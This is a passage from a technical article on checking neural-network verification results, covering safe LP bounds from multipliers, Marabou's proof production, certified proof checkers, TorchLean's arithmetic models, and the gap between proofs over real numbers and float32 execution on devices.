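This approach does not need directed rounding, so it suggests a way around the GPU problem. A verifier can compute a matrix product with a fast library and then widen the result by an error bound, provided the bound applies to that library. A bound for correctly rounded float32 operations would not cover a product that the library computes on tensor cores.

### Checking the answer instead of the solver

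A verifier can also accept an approximate answer from an ordinary linear-programming solver and turn it into a safe bound. Suppose the problem is to minimise c·x subject to Ax = b and l ≤ x ≤ u. Besides a solution, the solver returns a list of multipliers w, one per equation. For any w whatsoever, every permitted x satisfies

c·x = w·b + (c − Aᵀw)·x.

The last term is a sum with one part per variable, and the limits l and u give the smallest possible value of each part. Adding these values to w·b gives a valid lower bound on c·x. Poor multipliers make the bound looser but never wrong, so the verifier needs exact fractions or directed rounding only for this short calculation.

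In the earlier example, the output m satisfies m + 10⁻⁷x = 0.0001. With a multiplier of 1, the safe lower bound on m is 0.0001 − 10⁻⁷ × 2000 = −0.0001. This bound is not positive, so the verifier cannot discard the case, regardless of the solver's result.

The same idea can justify a complete "safe" verdict. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) extended Marabou to record a proof that a separate program can check. The proof is a tree that branches wherever Marabou split a ReLU into active and inactive cases. Each leaf contains either multipliers that combine the equations into a contradiction or a variable whose lower bound exceeds its upper bound. Farkas' lemma, a classical theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever the linear constraints have no solution.

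Isac and colleagues illustrate this with a small network:

b₁ = x₁ − x₂, f₁ = ReLU(b₁), b₂ = −2f₁, y = ReLU(b₂).

The input x₁ is between 2 and 3, x₂ is between −1 and 1, and a violation is an output y between 0.25 and 0.5. The proof tree has three leaves.

| First ReLU | Second ReLU | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Inactive | Not split | b₁ must be at most 0, but x₁ − x₂ is at least 1 |
| Active | Inactive | y is 0, but must be at least 0.25 |
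| Active | Active | b₂ must be at least 0, but is at most −2 |

In the last leaf, the multipliers −2, 1 and −2 apply to the equations x₁ − x₂ − b₁ = 0, −2f₁ − b₂ = 0 and b₁ − f₁ = 0. The multiplied equations add up to −2x₁ + 2x₂ − b₂ = 0. Within the limits, the left side is at most −4 + 2 − 0 = −2, so it cannot be zero. If rounding had changed the last multiplier to −1.99, the sum would also contain 0.01b₁ − 0.01f₁. These extra terms add at most 0.04, because b₁ cannot exceed 4, so the left side would still be negative and the proof would still hold.

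Isac and colleagues tested the method on 180 problems about the ACAS Xu networks. Marabou reported 113 of them safe, and the proofs had more than 1.46 million leaves in total. The checker rejected 77 leaves, in 16 of the proofs. The SMT solver cvc5 then proved each of the 77 cases in under 20 seconds, so Marabou's verdicts were right despite the errors in its recorded proofs. Recording the proofs added 5.7 percent to the running time on average, although Isac and colleagues had to switch off some of Marabou's bound-tightening techniques because the proof format did not yet support them.

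The checker is much simpler than Marabou and needs no division, but it can also be wrong. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that the version built into Marabou is written in C++ and calculates in floating point. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) describes a replacement written in Imandra, a combined programming language and proof tool. Both the replacement and the program extracted from it use exact arithmetic. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) describes a later version, Imarabou, which has proofs that its checks are valid.

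*Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) argues that this division of labour is practical because verifying a whole verifier would be close to infeasible, and it calls for extending certified checking to more solvers. However, proofs can be long because a proof tree can have exponentially many leaves.

### One network, several kinds of arithmetic

*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) combines the network, its arithmetic and the checker in one system. It is built in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant whose small core program, the *kernel*, checks every proof. The user defines a network once, as a graph of operations, and then chooses what kind of numbers the operations act on.

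| Numbers | Use | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Real numbers | Stating and proving theorems | Defined in Lean |
| Intervals and linear bounds | Enclosing outputs | Proved sound for a limited set of operations |
| Real numbers, rounded after every operation | Bounding rounding error | Proved, without infinities or NaN |
| Bit-level float32 | Running the network inside Lean | Proved to match the rounded model while all values stay finite |
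| Lean's built-in floats and GPU routines | Fast execution | Trusted or tested, not proved |

The rounded model also accepts other formats, so it could describe the three-term neuron in the toy format. At x = 0.375, the same graph would give 0.375 over the real numbers and 0.25 with rounding. One can then prove a statement about the difference between these results without relying on separate descriptions of the network that might not match.

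The bit-level model is very slow. One step of an experiment with a neural controller took 0.015 seconds in ordinary Python and 1,212 seconds in TorchLean. TorchLean's own bounds are also weaker than those of specialised tools. On 30 MNIST problems, its best method proved 6 safe, while bounds from an external α-CROWN program would prove 13. TorchLean treats such a program as untrusted and accepts its bounds only after checking them against the graph.

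George and colleagues call the six results "Lean-verified", but Lean computed them with its built-in floats to save time. Lean's kernel cannot prove anything about these floats, so the results still depend on an unproved assumption about rounding in the check itself. Marabou's C++ checker has the same weakness.

### What a checked proof covers

A proof checker establishes that a theorem follows from its assumptions. In both Tobler and colleagues' certifier and Marabou's proofs, the theorem is about a network that computes with real numbers. Murray's float32 counterexamples concerned a different function with the same weights, so they did not contradict the Dafny proof.

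One way to extend such a theorem to the execution is to subtract an allowance for rounding from the margin, as Murray's certifier does. The alternative is to prove the property for a rounded model, as TorchLean allows, and then show that the device follows that model. George and colleagues do not prove this last step but explicitly assume that additions, multiplications and ReLUs on the device match the bit-level model. The device must also treat subnormal numbers as the model does, add in the same order, and use fused operations only where the model does. Otherwise the theorem, though still true, does not apply to the device.

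The network in the theorem also has to be the deployed one. Marabou simplifies each problem before it starts recording a proof, so the proof does not cover the simplification. TorchLean uses a Python script to convert ONNX files for its MNIST test, and a mistake in the script would give a valid proof about the wrong network. Comparing the outputs of the original and converted networks on many inputs can reveal such a mistake, but it cannot rule one out.
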